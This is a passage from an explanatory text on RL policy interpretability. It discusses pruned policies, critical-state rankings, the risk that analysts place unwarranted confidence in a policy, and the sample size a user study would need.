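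The abstraction also has to suit the default action. Pouget and colleagues point out that dropping the signs in CartPole would not work if the default were "move right". A push to the right can save a pole that leans right but topple one that leans left, and without signs the two states would share an entry.

### A pruned policy is not the original

A pruned run is easier to follow than an original one, but it shows a different policy. Two policies can earn the same reward and still behave differently in ways the reward does not measure. If a driving simulator gives no penalty for going through red lights, the pruned policy may ignore them without losing reward, even though the original always stops. Pruning may also replace a dangerous behavior in the original with a harmless default, and a detailed analysis of the pruned policy would then miss the fault.

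The analyst can check for such differences by computing the original policy's action at every step of a pruned run. Where the two actions match, the default describes what the original would have done. Where they differ, the analyst has learned only that the original's choice was unnecessary for the reward. The check covers only the situations that the pruned policy reaches, so the analyst also has to watch runs of the original.

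### Confidence that the policy does not deserve

Pouget and colleagues name one main risk of their work, "incorrectly increasing confidence in a policy". A short list of sensible decisions may reassure an analyst who hasn't seen the states that the ranking runs missed. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this concern is realistic. In the driving study, people who had seen a policy's critical states were less likely than people in the other groups to take control in critical situations. This was true even of the worse policy, although they trusted it less than the better one.

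Huang and colleagues also consider policies that perform well but have strange critical states. They suspect that users should not trust such a policy, because it probably will not cope with situations outside its training. They acknowledge that their method puts a considerable burden on users, who must know the task and guess how the policy would act in states they have not seen. Showing users more states, critical or not, could correct wrong guesses.

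Researchers could test decision rankings directly by planting known faults in some policies and leaving others intact. Some participants would see the top-ranked decisions, and others would see frequently visited states, random states or an ordinary recording. The intact policies are necessary because a participant who distrusted everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose 40% of people find a fault using a recording and 60% find it using a ranking. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 95 people in each group, compared with the 20 per group in Huang and colleagues' driving study.
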